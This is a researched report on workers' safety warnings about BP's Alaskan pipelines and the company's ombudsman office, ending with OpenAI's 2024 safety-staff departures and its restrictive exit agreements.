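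In early 2003 BP's staff were again asking for better access to the transit lines. They had requested $2.5 million for permanent equipment to launch and receive pigs, mainly on the eastern side of the field. They wrote that cleaning would remove sediment and slow corrosion, and that smart pigs were necessary to evaluate the pipes fully. Of the oil companies that shared the field's costs with BP, ConocoPhillips had rejected the request and ExxonMobil wanted to see an overall strategy before agreeing. BP withdrew the request and planned to spend $1 million on preliminary work for temporary or portable equipment.

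### The letter from six employees and the 2001 review

In 1999, six employees of the trans-Alaska pipeline wrote to BP's chief executive, John Browne. BP was one of the pipeline's owners, so Browne had some influence over how its operator, Alyeska, ran it. But the letter concerned a different pipeline from the two that leaked in 2006, and Alyeska cleaned and inspected it far more often than those two were. The letter therefore doesn't show that workers had foreseen the spill, though it does show that workers in the Alaskan oil industry were already appealing to the top of BP.

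In 2001 BP commissioned a review after workers at Prudhoe Bay complained that the company was neglecting equipment. The reviewers interviewed about 300 employees and contractors and collected more than 700 concerns. They described maintenance backlogs as "unacceptable" and found a "fundamental culture of mistrust", according to ProPublica, which obtained the report. Their most urgent findings concerned valves, emergency shutdown systems, and gas and fire detectors.

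BP told Congress in 2007 that relatively few of the 700 concerns had been about corrosion management. The company had an interest in saying so, but the findings ProPublica reported do mostly concern other equipment. The review was a good guide to how BP maintained the field, but reading it would not have led a manager to inspect the inside of the transit lines.

That November, *Corrosion Monitoring of Non-Common Carrier North Slope Pipelines*, a review by the outside firm Coffman Engineers for the state of Alaska, covered BP's corrosion work in 2000. In a draft, the firm wrote that only smart pigs could show the full extent of internal and external corrosion. It asked whether BP pigged every suitable line and whether it planned to equip the eastern pipelines for smart pigs. Jay Inslee, a congressman from Washington state, told the hearing that these passages had disappeared from the final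 version.

The Associated Press found that Coffman toned the report down significantly after BP responded to the draft. Susan Harvey, a state official who had worked on the review, told congressional staff she believed she had lost the assignment because of pressure from BP. Marshall said that BP had looked into this and found no evidence of pressure, though it had not interviewed everyone involved. Companies often correct mistakes in draft audits, but the question about whether BP planned to smart-pig its eastern lines wasn't a mistake, and the answer would have been useful to the state.

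### Alaska's 2002 order

In 2002 Alaska's environmental regulator reached a formal agreement with BP, known as a compliance order by consent, that dealt with both transit lines. The state was worried that sediment would interfere with leak detection. Its timetable required BP to take these steps, among others:

| Deadline in 2002 | What BP had to do |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Measure sediment in both lines near the first pump station, and modify the eastern line's pig receiver |
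| 30 June | Run a pig through the eastern pipeline between the pump station and a nearby junction |
| 30 September | Pig segments of the western line if necessary |
| 31 December | Install and test meters, and check that leak detection met the rules |

ProPublica reported that Alaska struggled for two years to make BP comply with the order and clear out the sediment. In October 2006, congressional leaders could not tell which steps the company had taken, but BP had not run a pig through the full length of either line between the order and the spill.

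BP's operations manager at Prudhoe Bay had signed the order, but Marshall told Congress that he first heard about solids in the lines after the March 2006 spill. Robert Malone, who became head of BP America in July 2006, later wrote that nobody had given him or Marshall the relevant information before they testified. If that is right, a written warning about sediment in these pipes reached the manager who ran the field but not the subsidiary's president.

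### HSE-1838 and the coupon crew

In 2002 Woollam decided to cut the crew that collected corrosion coupons from eight workers to six. Workers objected in a safety complaint that BP numbered HSE-1838. Marc Kovac, a BP employee, wrote in a safety complaint that managers had suggested rebuilding the coupon-pulling equipment less often and possibly not pressure-testing it. He warned that this could lead to equipment failures, spills and injuries, ProPublica reported.

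Woollam later said that workers were pulling 25% fewer coupons, so he needed 25% fewer people. He also said he had been under no budget pressure because the group's budget was growing. But an undated BP slide lists a 25% cut in coupons on the western side of the field among ways "to make stretch budget", with an estimated saving of $250,000. Woollam may also have had technical reasons for the cut.

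Marshall learned of the dispute in early 2003 from the employees' safety committee and an outside contact whom workers could approach. BP brought in two outside investigators, Paul Flaherty and the lawyer Billie Garde. They found an atmosphere of intimidation in Woollam's group that might be keeping people from raising safety concerns, and recommended coaching for him. BP restored the crew to eight people and went back to pulling as many coupons as before.

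The complaint therefore succeeded on staffing about three years before the spill, but it did less to reduce fear among the workers. When Garde and Flaherty returned in 2004 to look into another matter, they still found a chilled atmosphere in the group.

### Chuck Hamel, Jeanne Pascal and BP's probation

Many workers took their complaints outside the company through Chuck Hamel, a former oil broker who lived in Virginia. Hamel passed documents and allegations to regulators, members of Congress and journalists without revealing who had supplied them. Workers had reason to value this anonymity, because Alyeska had hired private investigators in 1990 to spy on Hamel and find his sources. But officials often received a complaint second-hand and could not question the person who had seen the fault.

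In most years, an official who received such a complaint could have done little about the transit lines. Federal pipeline safety rules did not cover them because they operated at low pressure and crossed unpopulated land, so workers could not count on the whistleblower protection tied to those rules.

BP's Alaskan subsidiary was on probation after pleading guilty to a felony in 1999 over illegal dumping at an offshore oilfield. The probation lasted five years, and BP promised to reform its maintenance and protect employees who spoke out about safety. A court probation officer in Anchorage could report a breach to the judge. Jeanne Pascal, a lawyer at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), handled debarment, meaning a ban on contracts with the federal government. Neither could order BP to run a cleaning or inspection device through a pipe, but both could threaten the company with consequences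 that would cost it far more than doing so.

In May 2004, at Pascal's request, a petroleum engineer named Charles Champion wrote to her about a conversation with a former BP corrosion supervisor. The supervisor had told him that managers were neglecting corrosion control and delaying repairs to save money, and that they used procedures to hide the problems from their superiors. He considered the pipes a hazard to workers. Champion found the supervisor sincere and knowledgeable, but the letter did not identify a particular pipeline.

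The EPA's debarment office and the court's probation office asked BP to investigate the harassment claims. BP hired the law firm Vinson & Elkins, which delivered its study on 20 October 2004. The two offices lost most of their leverage over BP when the probation expired in January 2005, 14 months before the spill.

### The Vinson & Elkins study

The lawyers investigated allegations that managers had harassed workers who raised concerns about health, safety and the environment, and that people had falsified corrosion data. They interviewed about 45 people. Overall, they concluded that the corrosion group had an atmosphere that "chills reporting" of such concerns, especially among several members of the coupon crew.

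The lawyers described Woollam's management style as aggressive. They also found that pressure on contractors to meet targets, such as a low number of recorded injuries, had created an environment "where fear of retaliation and intimidation did occur". Marshall recalled that the lawyers had found no sign that Woollam was still harassing people, but thought the earlier fear remained. They recommended removing him from supervision. BP moved him to a job outside Alaska in which he supervised nobody.

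Accounts of the study differ on whether it cleared BP of falsifying data. Marshall described it to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce as a very extensive review that covered falsification as well as harassment. ProPublica reported that the lawyers had not examined the allegations thoroughly and could not conclude whether fraud had occurred. The lawyers quoted workers at length on "pencil whipping", or recording inspections that nobody had properly done. The lawyers probably left the question open, since ProPublica had the report and described its limits specifically.

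In the same study, the lawyers called corrosion control a major issue because of the field's age and conditions, but wrote that the field was not generally "prone to catastrophic failure". BP had hired them to investigate how managers treated people, so they had little basis for judging the inside of a pipe that no smart pig had entered for years. Their statement could easily reassure readers more than it should.

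### Corrosion and the budget in 2005

In April 2005 BP's own auditors criticised how the company budgeted for corrosion control. Managers first set a budget that would keep "lifting costs" flat, then decided what work it would cover. Lifting costs are what a company spends to produce each barrel. If a field's output falls by 10%, spending must also fall by 10% to keep the cost per barrel level, even though there is just as much pipe to maintain and it is older. The auditors wrote that this practice encouraged behaviour that worked against keeping the pipes sound.

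Marshall answered that lifting costs had risen from $1.89 to $5.22 a barrel since he took over in 2001, and that spending on corrosion had grown by 80%. He blamed a belief in cost-cutting left over from the late 1990s, when oil was cheap, and regretted not doing more to change it. The figures suggest that BP had loosened the budget, but people working on corrosion were still behaving as if it were tight.

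Sprague, who had answered Woollam's question about smart pigs in 2001, was one of them. The same month he wrote to a colleague that the field had more than 1,000 places with corrosion under insulation, a dozen road crossings that needed digging up, and infrastructure "hanging-on with no margin for error". He was arguing about work schedules and did not mention the transit lines, and the people who received the email already knew most of what it said. It is still the most forceful description of the field's condition in the documents BP later gave Congress.

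Ultrasonic checks on the western line began to show more corrosion in 2004 and showed more again in 2005. BP responded by inspecting more often and, in late 2005, planned a smart-pig run for the following year, but the line leaked before the run took place.

### The spill and the August shutdown

After the March spill, the federal Department of Transportation took charge of the transit lines. On 15 March 2006 it ordered BP to clean both lines and inspect them with smart pigs. BP worried that the pigs would get stuck, or would push enough sediment ahead of them to damage the trans-Alaska pipeline. BP spent months estimating how much sediment the lines held, and in June it asked the department to relax the order.

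On 9 March, John Dengler of BP emailed a colleague about the eastern line between Flow Station 2 and Flow Station 1. He seemed to remember that solids had once clogged it too badly for an ultrasonic meter to take readings, and he asked whether his colleague thought the steel there had corroded. Two weeks later, an operations leader at Flow Station 2 warned his manager that nobody had pigged the line in more than 15 years and that he did not know what to expect. The manager passed the warning on, adding that weekly pigging would be "extreme overkill" and that two to four times a year would be enough.

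BP finally ran a smart pig through part of the eastern line in late July, found severe corrosion, and then discovered a 23-barrel leak in the section Dengler had asked about five months earlier. He had apparently been recalling solids that he and his colleague both knew about, which suggests that some people at BP had known about them before the March spill.

On 6 August BP announced it would shut down the whole field, and world oil prices rose by about 3%. Over the next few days inspectors judged the rest of the western transit line sound enough to use, so BP closed only the eastern half of the field and kept about 200,000 barrels a day flowing. BP decided to replace all 16 miles of transit line, although it believed ten miles were still in good condition.

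### The hearing and the guilty plea

Woollam appeared before the House committee on 7 September 2006 and refused to answer questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Malone called BP's recent failures unacceptable. Marshall said BP had not thought the lines had a corrosion problem. When the chairman asked whether money had prevented smart pigging, Marshall replied, "Budget is not the issue, no."

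He was probably right that BP could easily afford the pigs. But in April 2007 the company gave Congress emails about cutting inspections and inhibitor to meet budgets, including the exchanges about Woollam's plans in 2001. The committee's leaders wrote that the emails raised questions about the accuracy of Marshall's testimony. Malone asked them to postpone a second hearing and apologised that BP had not produced the material earlier.

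At that hearing, on 16 May 2007, BP released a report by the consultants Booz Allen Hamilton. *Savings undercut pipeline upkeep* (Loy, 2007) reports that the consultants found that BP lacked a good process for assessing corrosion risk and that its staff had made "tradeoffs" to meet budget targets. The consultants also concluded that bigger budgets alone would not have prevented the failures. That conclusion fits the prices in Woollam's email. BP ran 370 cleaning pigs a year and could have found the money for two smart pigs, but it had convinced itself that these lines didn't need them.

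In November 2007 BP's Alaskan subsidiary pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour under the Clean Water Act over the March 2006 spill. It agreed to pay $20 million: a $12 million fine, $4 million in restitution to Alaska and $4 million for environmental work in the Arctic. It also went back on probation for three years. Prosecutors said that BP had ignored warning signs and failed to clean and inspect the line properly.

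### Which warnings concerned the two lines

Prosecutors blamed BP for letting sediment build up in two slow-flowing pipelines without cleaning them or measuring the damage from inside. The table compares the workers' warnings with that failure.

| Warning | What it concerned | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from six employees, 1999 | The trans-Alaska pipeline | No |
| Sprague's reply to Woollam, January 2001 | Pits in the western line; almost no inspection of the eastern | Yes, but he thought the western damage was growing very slowly |
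| Expert review, 2001 | Valves, detectors, shutdown systems and mistrust | Only on poor maintenance in general |
| Coffman's draft, November 2001 | The need for smart pigs | Yes, but from outside engineers |
| Alaska's order, 2002 | Sediment in both lines | Yes, but to protect leak detection |
| HSE-1838 | A smaller coupon crew | Partial |
| Request for pigging equipment, by early 2003 | Sediment and missing inspections, including on transit lines | Yes |
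| Former supervisor's account to Pascal, 2004 | Neglected corrosion control and late repairs | Partial; no particular line |
| Vinson & Elkins study, 2004 | Fear in the corrosion group | No, though fear may have hidden other warnings |

HSE-1838 concerned relevant work, since coupons detect internal corrosion. But two more workers pulling coupons would probably not have found the pit under the caribou crossing. A coupon shows little about corrosion in a low spot some distance down the pipe, and BP had restored the crew by the time the western line leaked.

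Woollam's group might have raised more concerns about the transit lines if people had been less afraid of him. Marshall told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that he had no evidence anyone had suppressed a concern that could have led to an improvement, but acknowledged that it was possible. Such evidence would be hard to find, because workers who decide to keep quiet seldom write that down. Specialists such as Sprague described the state of the lines when Woollam asked them, so fear can't be the whole explanation.

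BP would have had a good chance of preventing the March spill if it had followed the three-year schedule that Woollam suggested in January 2001. If the pit under the crossing grew steadily after 1998, a smart pig would have found it about 40% of the way through the wall in 2001 and more than 75% in 2004. If the corrosion sped up only when the plant began sending more viscous oil in 2004, a run that year might have come too early to show much. In either case, running a cleaning pig every few weeks, as on the trans-Alaska pipeline, would have removed much of the water and sediment.

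## BP Alaska after the spill: the ombudsman's office and later warnings

In September 2006, six months after the western transit line leaked, BP appointed Stanley Sporkin, a retired federal judge and former general counsel of the CIA, as ombudsman to hear complaints from its workers across the United States. *BP gets an ombudsman* (Beard, 2006) reported that he would have a staff of two and a 24-hour call centre. Sporkin had heard Chuck Hamel's 1993 lawsuit against Alyeska, according to the campaign group Oil Change International. Robert Malone, the new head of BP America, told Congress that Sporkin would also review every allegation that North Slope employees had raised since 2000, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *House hearing uncovers BP corrosion personnel issues*.

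In an interview in Ombuds Blog's *Stanley Sporkin Answers Questions About Ombuds* (2011), Sporkin explained the purpose of the office. He said that employees who would not approach their supervisors had been taking their concerns to outsiders, who often went straight to the authorities, and that this had "denied the firm an opportunity to fix the matter promptly". But if a company hears about a fault first and fixes it, a regulator may never learn of it.

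### An outside office on a BP contract

The office stood outside BP's management, but BP paid for it and decided whether to keep it. Like most such offices, it could only recommend remedies. Sporkin worked under a contract with BP America, which extended it twice and kept its terms confidential. His deputy was Billie Garde, the lawyer who, with Paul Flaherty, had investigated the coupon crew's complaint. In April 2010 Garde told a man who had complained about a BP platform in the Gulf of Mexico that the office did not act as BP's legal counsel.

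On 3 February 2010 Sporkin described the office's work in a letter to John Minge, the president of BP's Alaskan subsidiary, who needed it to answer questions from two members of Congress, Henry Waxman and Bart Stupak. Leopold quoted long passages of the letter in *BP's Ombudsman Gave Congress Wrong Information About Employee Retaliation*, an article for the left-leaning site Truthout. Sporkin wrote that the office had recorded 202 concerns since 2006, 112 of them from people working on or supporting BP's North Slope operations.

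| Type of concern from Alaska | Number |
|---|---|
| Harassment, intimidation, retaliation and discrimination | 35 |
| Personal safety | 25 |
| Process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks) | 20 |
| Human resources | 11 |
| Condition of equipment | 9 |
| Industrial safety | 5 |
| Leadership | 4 |
| Environment | 3 |

By October 2010 the ombudsman's office had received 252 concerns, 148 of them from Alaska, according to ProPublica's *BP to Shutter the Safety Watchdog Despite Rise in Employee Concerns*. It received two-thirds more concerns in 2009 than in 2008. The increase could mean that BP's operations were getting worse or that more workers trusted the office, and we can't tell from these figures which.

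Sporkin wrote that retaliation by contractors was the largest category of complaint. Some contractors had also resisted giving the office information, according to the Associated Press' *BP Considers Ending Whistleblower Program*. The office, then, had the most trouble with contractors, which employed many of the people who inspected BP's pipes.

### Stuart Sneed and the cracked pipe

Stuart Sneed was a pipeline technician for one such contractor, Acuren. In August 2006, shortly before Sporkin's appointment, he found a jagged two-inch crack in an oil transit line. Workers nearby were grinding down welds, which threw off sparks. Sneed feared that the sparks would ignite stray gas or that the grinding would make the crack worse, so he ordered the workers to stop. That week he had also complained that inspectors were faking their reports.

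Sneed's supervisor, who had not looked at the crack, scolded him for stopping the job and called the damage superficial. The next day the supervisor singled him out at a morning briefing, and within a couple of hours emailed colleagues to ask for complaints or safety concerns that would justify firing him. About two weeks later Sneed lost his job over what ProPublica called a trumped-up safety infraction. Leopold dates the dismissal to 2007, but an earlier date seems likelier, since Garde and Flaherty gave BP's executives their report on the affair in late 2006.

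Investigators interviewed dozens of workers, most of whom described Sneed as probably "the most careful technician on the Slope". The investigators' report confirmed his account of how the supervisor had treated him, and BP's own inspectors confirmed that the crack deserved concern.

None of this got Sneed his job back. He lost a long and expensive legal battle with Acuren. Flaherty said in 2010 that the industry had blacklisted Sneed and that he had been out of work since 2007. BP did not employ Sneed and could not simply reinstate him, but Acuren depended on BP for work and would have found it hard to ignore a firm request. Sneed said BP never intervened on his behalf. Flaherty worried that other workers would stay silent because they knew what had happened to Sneed.

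### What the contracts rewarded

Garde and Flaherty found that many workers felt pressure to put production ahead of safety and quality. BP's contractors received a 25% bonus tied to BP's production figures, so an inspector who stopped a job, even over a real hazard, could cost his employer money if the delay reduced oil production. This gave his supervisor a reason to treat the stoppage, rather than the hazard, as the problem.

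Contractors also had incentives to report large numbers of completed inspections. A careful one-hour inspection counted the same as a careless five-minute one, and Sneed said workers routinely falsified reports as a result. In 2006 another worker told a BP investigator that a team had produced 2,500 completed reports from a weekend in remote territory, and that he suspected the tests were fake. A team of ten inspectors working two 12-hour days would have had less than six minutes for each report, including travel between pipes.

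In 2007 a safety engineer quickly found a pattern of problems in a pipeline system that inspectors had passed for five years. Inspectors can miss damage honestly, so this doesn't prove fraud. ProPublica's *BP Accidents Past and Present* reported that some of BP's pipeline inspectors in Alaska lacked proper certification or training. The incentives would also have discouraged an honest inspector from spending longer on a suspicious section of pipe.

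### The accidents of 2007 to 2009

BP's Alaskan operations had several more serious accidents while the ombudsman's office was open. In August 2007 an oil hose ruptured at Gathering Center 1 and sprayed a gas turbine, which caught fire. No alarm sounded, but a mechanic on patrol saw smoke and fled. State investigators found that someone had improvised the hose's position, leaving it rubbing against the hot engine, and that the fire and gas detectors had no power, according to ProPublica (2010). The 2001 review had made replacing the gas detectors a priority.

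In September 2008 part of a high-pressure gas line blew apart, throwing a 28-foot length of steel nearly 1,000 feet across the tundra. The gas did not ignite. Robert Bea, an engineering professor who had worked for BP on the North Slope, said that a spark could have made the rupture catastrophic. Sneed had raised concerns about parts of the high-pressure gas system before he left Acuren. ProPublica does not identify those parts or the cause of the rupture, so it is unclear whether he had warned about the pipe that failed.

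Three more accidents followed in 2009 on the same network of gas pipelines and compressor stations. One nearly caused an explosion that could have destroyed an entire facility. Members of Congress blamed that accident on malfunctioning safety and backup equipment.

The courts examined a November 2009 spill more closely. An 18-inch pipe in the Lisburne field, next to Prudhoe Bay, carried oil, water and gas. Operators did not notice that its flow had stopped, because a larger pipe beside it was still delivering as much oil as they expected. They discovered the blockage on 14 November, and the frozen pipe burst 15 days later while BP was still working out what to do. BP first estimated that 45,828 gallons of oily material had escaped, according to Truthout's *BP's Other Ticking Time Bomb Prudhoe Bay*. About 13,000 gallons of it was oil.

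BP was still on probation for the 2006 spill, and prosecutors asked a judge to find that it had broken the terms, arguing that operators had ignored many low-temperature alarms. Loy's *Judge rules BP didn't violate probation* reports that Judge Ralph Beistline ruled in December 2011 that the government had not proved negligence. He accepted BP's finding that water and gas compounds had frozen in the pipe, and that neither corrosion nor poor maintenance had caused the rupture. He wrote that treating the alarms as unimportant was a mistake in hindsight, but reasonable by the industry's standards at the time.

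| Accident | Earlier warning | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine fire, August 2007 | The 2001 review's call to replace gas detectors | Yes for the silent alarms; no for the hose that started the fire |
| Gas-line rupture, September 2008 | Sneed's concerns about the high-pressure gas system | Partial; same system, but the section and cause are unclear |
| Near explosion, 2009 | The 2001 review's findings on shutdown and detection equipment | Partial; the same kind of equipment |
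| Lisburne spill, November 2009 | Workers' complaints about corrosion and inspections | No; the pipe froze |

BP's spokesman said the company had cut leaks from corrosion and erosion in Alaska by 42% between 2006 and 2009. It had also raised its Alaskan maintenance budget to nearly $195 million in 2007, four times the 2004 figure. These substantial changes suggest that the 2006 spill had altered how BP maintained its pipes. But the 42% figure doesn't measure how large or dangerous the remaining leaks were, and it leaves out failures such as unpowered detectors.

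On 1 October 2010 at least 148 of BP's North Slope pipelines had the company's lowest rating, an F, according to an internal document that ProPublica obtained. BP's workers said an F meant corrosion had eaten through more than 80% of the pipe wall. The company replied that a pipeline rated F was not necessarily dangerous at the time, and that it lowered the pressure in such lines until it had repaired them. It would not tell reporters whether 148 was unusually high. A federal consent decree later required BP to maintain an integrity programme for all 1,600 miles of its Prudhoe Bay pipelines and to pay for an independent monitor, according to the EPA.

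### What Sporkin told Congress about a gas line

In his letter to Minge, Sporkin cited one case to show the office's value. In the summer of 2008, he wrote, a worker had pointed out that BP had dropped its plan to run a smart pig that year through a high-pressure gas line near housing camps. After the office intervened, BP tested the riskiest parts of the line by other means, repaired several of them over the winter and ran the pig in 2009.

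Flaherty told Leopold that this account was wrong. He said that in late 2005 Sneed had come to him about corrosion on the line, that many ultrasonic inspections supported the concern, and that BP officials had promised to fix it. Flaherty checked about every six months. In late spring 2008 he found that BP had made little progress, so he took the matter to the ombudsman's office, which classed it as a potential imminent danger.

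Leopold concluded that Sporkin had misinformed Congress, partly because Sneed no longer worked on the Slope in 2008. But in the passages Leopold quoted, Sporkin did not name the worker, and he was describing the cancelled pig run, not the first report of corrosion. Another worker could have reported the cancellation in 2008. The letter's clearer fault is that it left out the two and a half years when, according to Flaherty, BP had been promising repairs. Congress was trying to find out how BP handled employees' concerns, and the letter presented this case as a success. Flaherty said he told Sporkin about the error. An investigator for the House committee said Sporkin never sent a correction.

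Flaherty did agree with Sporkin that the office's involvement had persuaded Malone to take the line seriously, which makes this case the best evidence that the office could get something repaired. The evidence from the 2010 budget dispute is weaker. Several workers had told the office that planned cuts could create hazards, and Sporkin wrote that BP then reviewed the budget facility by facility and increased funding for some projects. More than a dozen employees and senior officials denied this to Leopold.

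### Lost trust and the end of the office

During 2010 some Acuren employees turned against the ombudsman's office. They told Leopold, in *Employees Say BP's Ombudsman's Office Neglected Their Safety, Retaliation Concerns*, that their cases had stalled for months. They also accused Garde of giving BP and Acuren a spreadsheet of complaints that included some employees' names. Acuren's Alaskan manager read from the spreadsheet at meetings and said he knew who the anonymous complainants were, according to people who attended.

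Leopold saw a copy of the spreadsheet, but that doesn't show who passed it on, and most of his sources were anonymous. In a letter to Acuren's staff on 9 July, Garde wrote that the office would consult confidential complainants before doing anything that might identify them. She also wrote that colleagues could often guess who had complained, because the person had already raised the matter internally. People close to the office said Garde looked into the alleged breach and found that the allegation had no merit. An outside investigator would have been more convincing, since Garde was the person accused.

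BP said it had investigated, or would investigate, every concern from Acuren's employees. Flaherty cut ties with the office on 29 August, writing that such programmes "require complete independence to protect worker identities and mutual trust". But Glenn Trimmer, a union leader at Prudhoe Bay, told the Associated Press that the office had done some good, and that workers were afraid to use OpenTalk, BP's internal reporting programme.

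In October 2010 BP announced that it would not extend the contract beyond June 2011. Its spokesman said the company had always meant to bring the work into OpenTalk once its own procedures were strong enough. But Jeanne Pascal, the former EPA lawyer, said BP's main aim in talks with the agency that February had been to get rid of the office, because the company wanted to control what the government learned.

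The ombudsman's office was apparently still open in August 2011, and it is unclear when it closed. In March 2014 BP settled its debarment case with the government. EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014) required BP to keep OpenTalk or something similar, let people use it anonymously, and forbid retaliation against employees and contractors. The agreement's section on reporting channels did not include an outside ombudsman.

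### The Valdez terminal in 2023

In February 2010 some managers at Alyeska also complained anonymously to BP's ombudsman about safety, maintenance and a decision to move about 30 safety and integrity engineers from Fairbanks to Anchorage, according to Truthout's *Dangerous Cost Cuts at Alyeska Pipeline*. A lawyer from Morgan Lewis investigated. OpEdNews reported that Alyeska acknowledged employees had become less comfortable taking concerns to senior managers, and that it promised a plan to improve this. People close to the ombudsman's office said Sporkin complained to BP that Alyeska had misdescribed the investigation, which he believed had confirmed several safety problems.

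Thirteen years later, after BP had sold its Alaskan business, Garde found similar complaints at Alyeska's terminal in Valdez, where tankers load oil from the pipeline. Employees had complained to a citizens' council that advises on the terminal's risks, and the council asked Garde to assess their concerns. In *Assessment of Risks and Safety Culture at Alyeska's Valdez Marine Terminal*, Garde (2023) concluded that there was a real risk of a serious accident in the near future.

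Most of the people Garde interviewed were worried about old equipment and postponed maintenance. One told her, "we are as safe as the budget allows." Some said they had faced retaliation for raising concerns, while others thought raising them was pointless because managers would do nothing. Alyeska still had an employee concerns programme and regularly surveyed its staff, but Garde judged that these had not stopped the decline.

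People who bring complaints to an investigator are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, and Garde acknowledged that her information was incomplete. She also had a long history with Alyeska and had represented a former state inspector in a lawsuit over its spying. Alyeska's own surveys are therefore important evidence. In them, a significant share of the workforce expected a serious incident, and the terminal scored far below industry benchmarks on safety culture. State inspectors had also cited it for breaking rules meant to prevent major accidents.

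Garde wrote that in every accident investigation she cited, employees had identified the likely cause beforehand and managers had ignored them, though she chose which investigations to cite.

Garde recommended that independent experts audit the terminal's whole system for preventing major accidents. Government oversight had also weakened. State and federal agencies had once supervised the pipeline through a joint office, but its role had shrunk, and the state's workplace safety agency now mostly responded to accidents and imminent dangers. Several people told her that Alyeska's former president and other managers believed a violation didn't count until a regulator found it.

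## OpenAI in 2024: the departures and the right-to-warn letter

At Theranos, Boeing and BP, an inspection or an accident eventually tested what employees had said. But the people who warned about OpenAI in 2024 were mostly worried about systems that nobody had built yet. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a non-profit research laboratory. It is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No federal agency licensed or inspected AI models, so OpenAI's employees had no equivalent of the FAA or CMS to complain to.

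In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats, according to Senator Warren's office (2024). Verma and Tiku, in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*, quoted former director Helen Toner as saying Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. An employee who went to the board in 2024 would have been appealing to a largely new set of directors, who knew that most of those who voted to fire Altman had lost their seats.

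### Who left, and what they said

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024. He had managed four people on Superalignment, the team working out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. He announced his departure in *William_S's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, where he described his work but gave no reason for leaving. When someone asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". Readers guessed from his silence and that of other former employees that OpenAI had made them sign something they could not mention.

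Daniel Kokotajlo left in April. OpenAI had hired him in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. He estimated a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. According to a *New York Times* report carried by NZ Herald, he told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. In an email to his team, Kokotajlo wrote that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

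Kokotajlo also described an event that, unlike his loss of confidence, others could check. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo said he had heard that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. When the board found out, he said, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

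Microsoft's spokesman denied this, saying the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model. The company later reversed itself, according to a letter Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent Altman in August. The letter refers to Microsoft's "admission" that an early version of GPT-4 was in use there before the safety approval. Kokotajlo, who had the story second-hand, was therefore right about the missing approval. Among the 2024 warnings, this comes closest to a match, although it confirms a skipped review rather than an accident.

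OpenAI also reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). On 14 May, the day after the company launched GPT-4o, the two leaders of Superalignment resigned. One of them, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had voted to fire Altman the previous November. He wrote in his farewell message that he was confident the company would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", though news reports often count him among the people who warned about OpenAI.

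Jan Leike, who led the team with him, at first posted only "I resigned". Three days later he explained why in a series of posts, which *OpenAI Exodus* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reproduces in full. Leike had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. He thought the company should put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (time on the company's computers) and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years.

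Most of this is a senior manager's judgement, but outsiders could partly check the complaint about compute. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to its Superalignment team's work over the next four years. A member of the team told the news site TechCrunch that the company often refused requests for a fraction of that, and Fortune also reported that the team never got what OpenAI had promised.

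The promise was worded loosely enough that OpenAI could have argued that most of the compute was still to come, since the team lasted ten months, about a fifth of the four years. Mowshowitz dismissed that reading as "Obvious Nonsense" in a later post, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to dissolve the team. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published a long reply to Leike, saying that safety work had to grow with each new model and that this might delay some releases, but they did not mention the compute. In a July letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five senators asked whether OpenAI still planned to honour the promise.

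Later that summer the complaints became more detailed. The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) recounts the newspaper's earlier finding that OpenAI had "squeezed", in a company representative's word, its safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to meet the May launch date. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the launch had been stressful but the company "didn't cut corners". OpenAI also told senators it had consulted more than 100 outside experts about the model's risks. The two sides roughly agreed on the timetable but disagreed about whether the testing was good enough. The complaint was about haste and did not identify a dangerous ability that the tests had missed.

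Kokotajlo estimated that by August only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained at OpenAI. He told Fortune that those who left had not coordinated their departures and were "individually giving up". He was a critic estimating from outside the company, and his figure doesn't show why each person left. Still, losing nearly half of a specialist group in a few months is a lot, even in an industry where researchers change jobs often.

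### The exit agreement

OpenAI paid many of its staff more in profit participation units than in salary. A unit gave its holder a share of the company's future profits, and employees treated it as equity. They could sell units only in tender offers, sales that OpenAI organised and controlled.

New OpenAI employees signed papers requiring anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose all their units, including vested units they had already earned. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over past events, so few people worried about the requirement. Employees who resigned found that OpenAI's release also barred them for life from criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who obtained the release, wrote that a former employee might break it by telling a friend that a published OpenAI paper was low-quality.

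Some departing employees got only seven days to sign. In one case OpenAI's lawyer refused to extend the deadline and discouraged the employee from consulting a lawyer, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), which quotes and discusses the documents Piper published. But the company gave people more time when they pushed back. When employees objected to losing their units, it threatened instead to exclude them from tender offers, which would have left them unable to sell those units.

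A lawyer who drafts employment agreements told Mowshowitz that asking for non-disparagement in return for equity was mostly standard, but that the seven-day deadline was not. Piper found no similar policy at the other leading AI companies, and TikTok was the only other large company she found doing something similar.

Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement. He valued his units at about $1.7 million, while Sayidali and colleagues give a figure of nearly $2 million. The units made up about 85% of his family's net worth, so without them the family would have had roughly $300,000. He appears to have been the first to refuse, and because he had not signed, he was free to say that the agreement existed.

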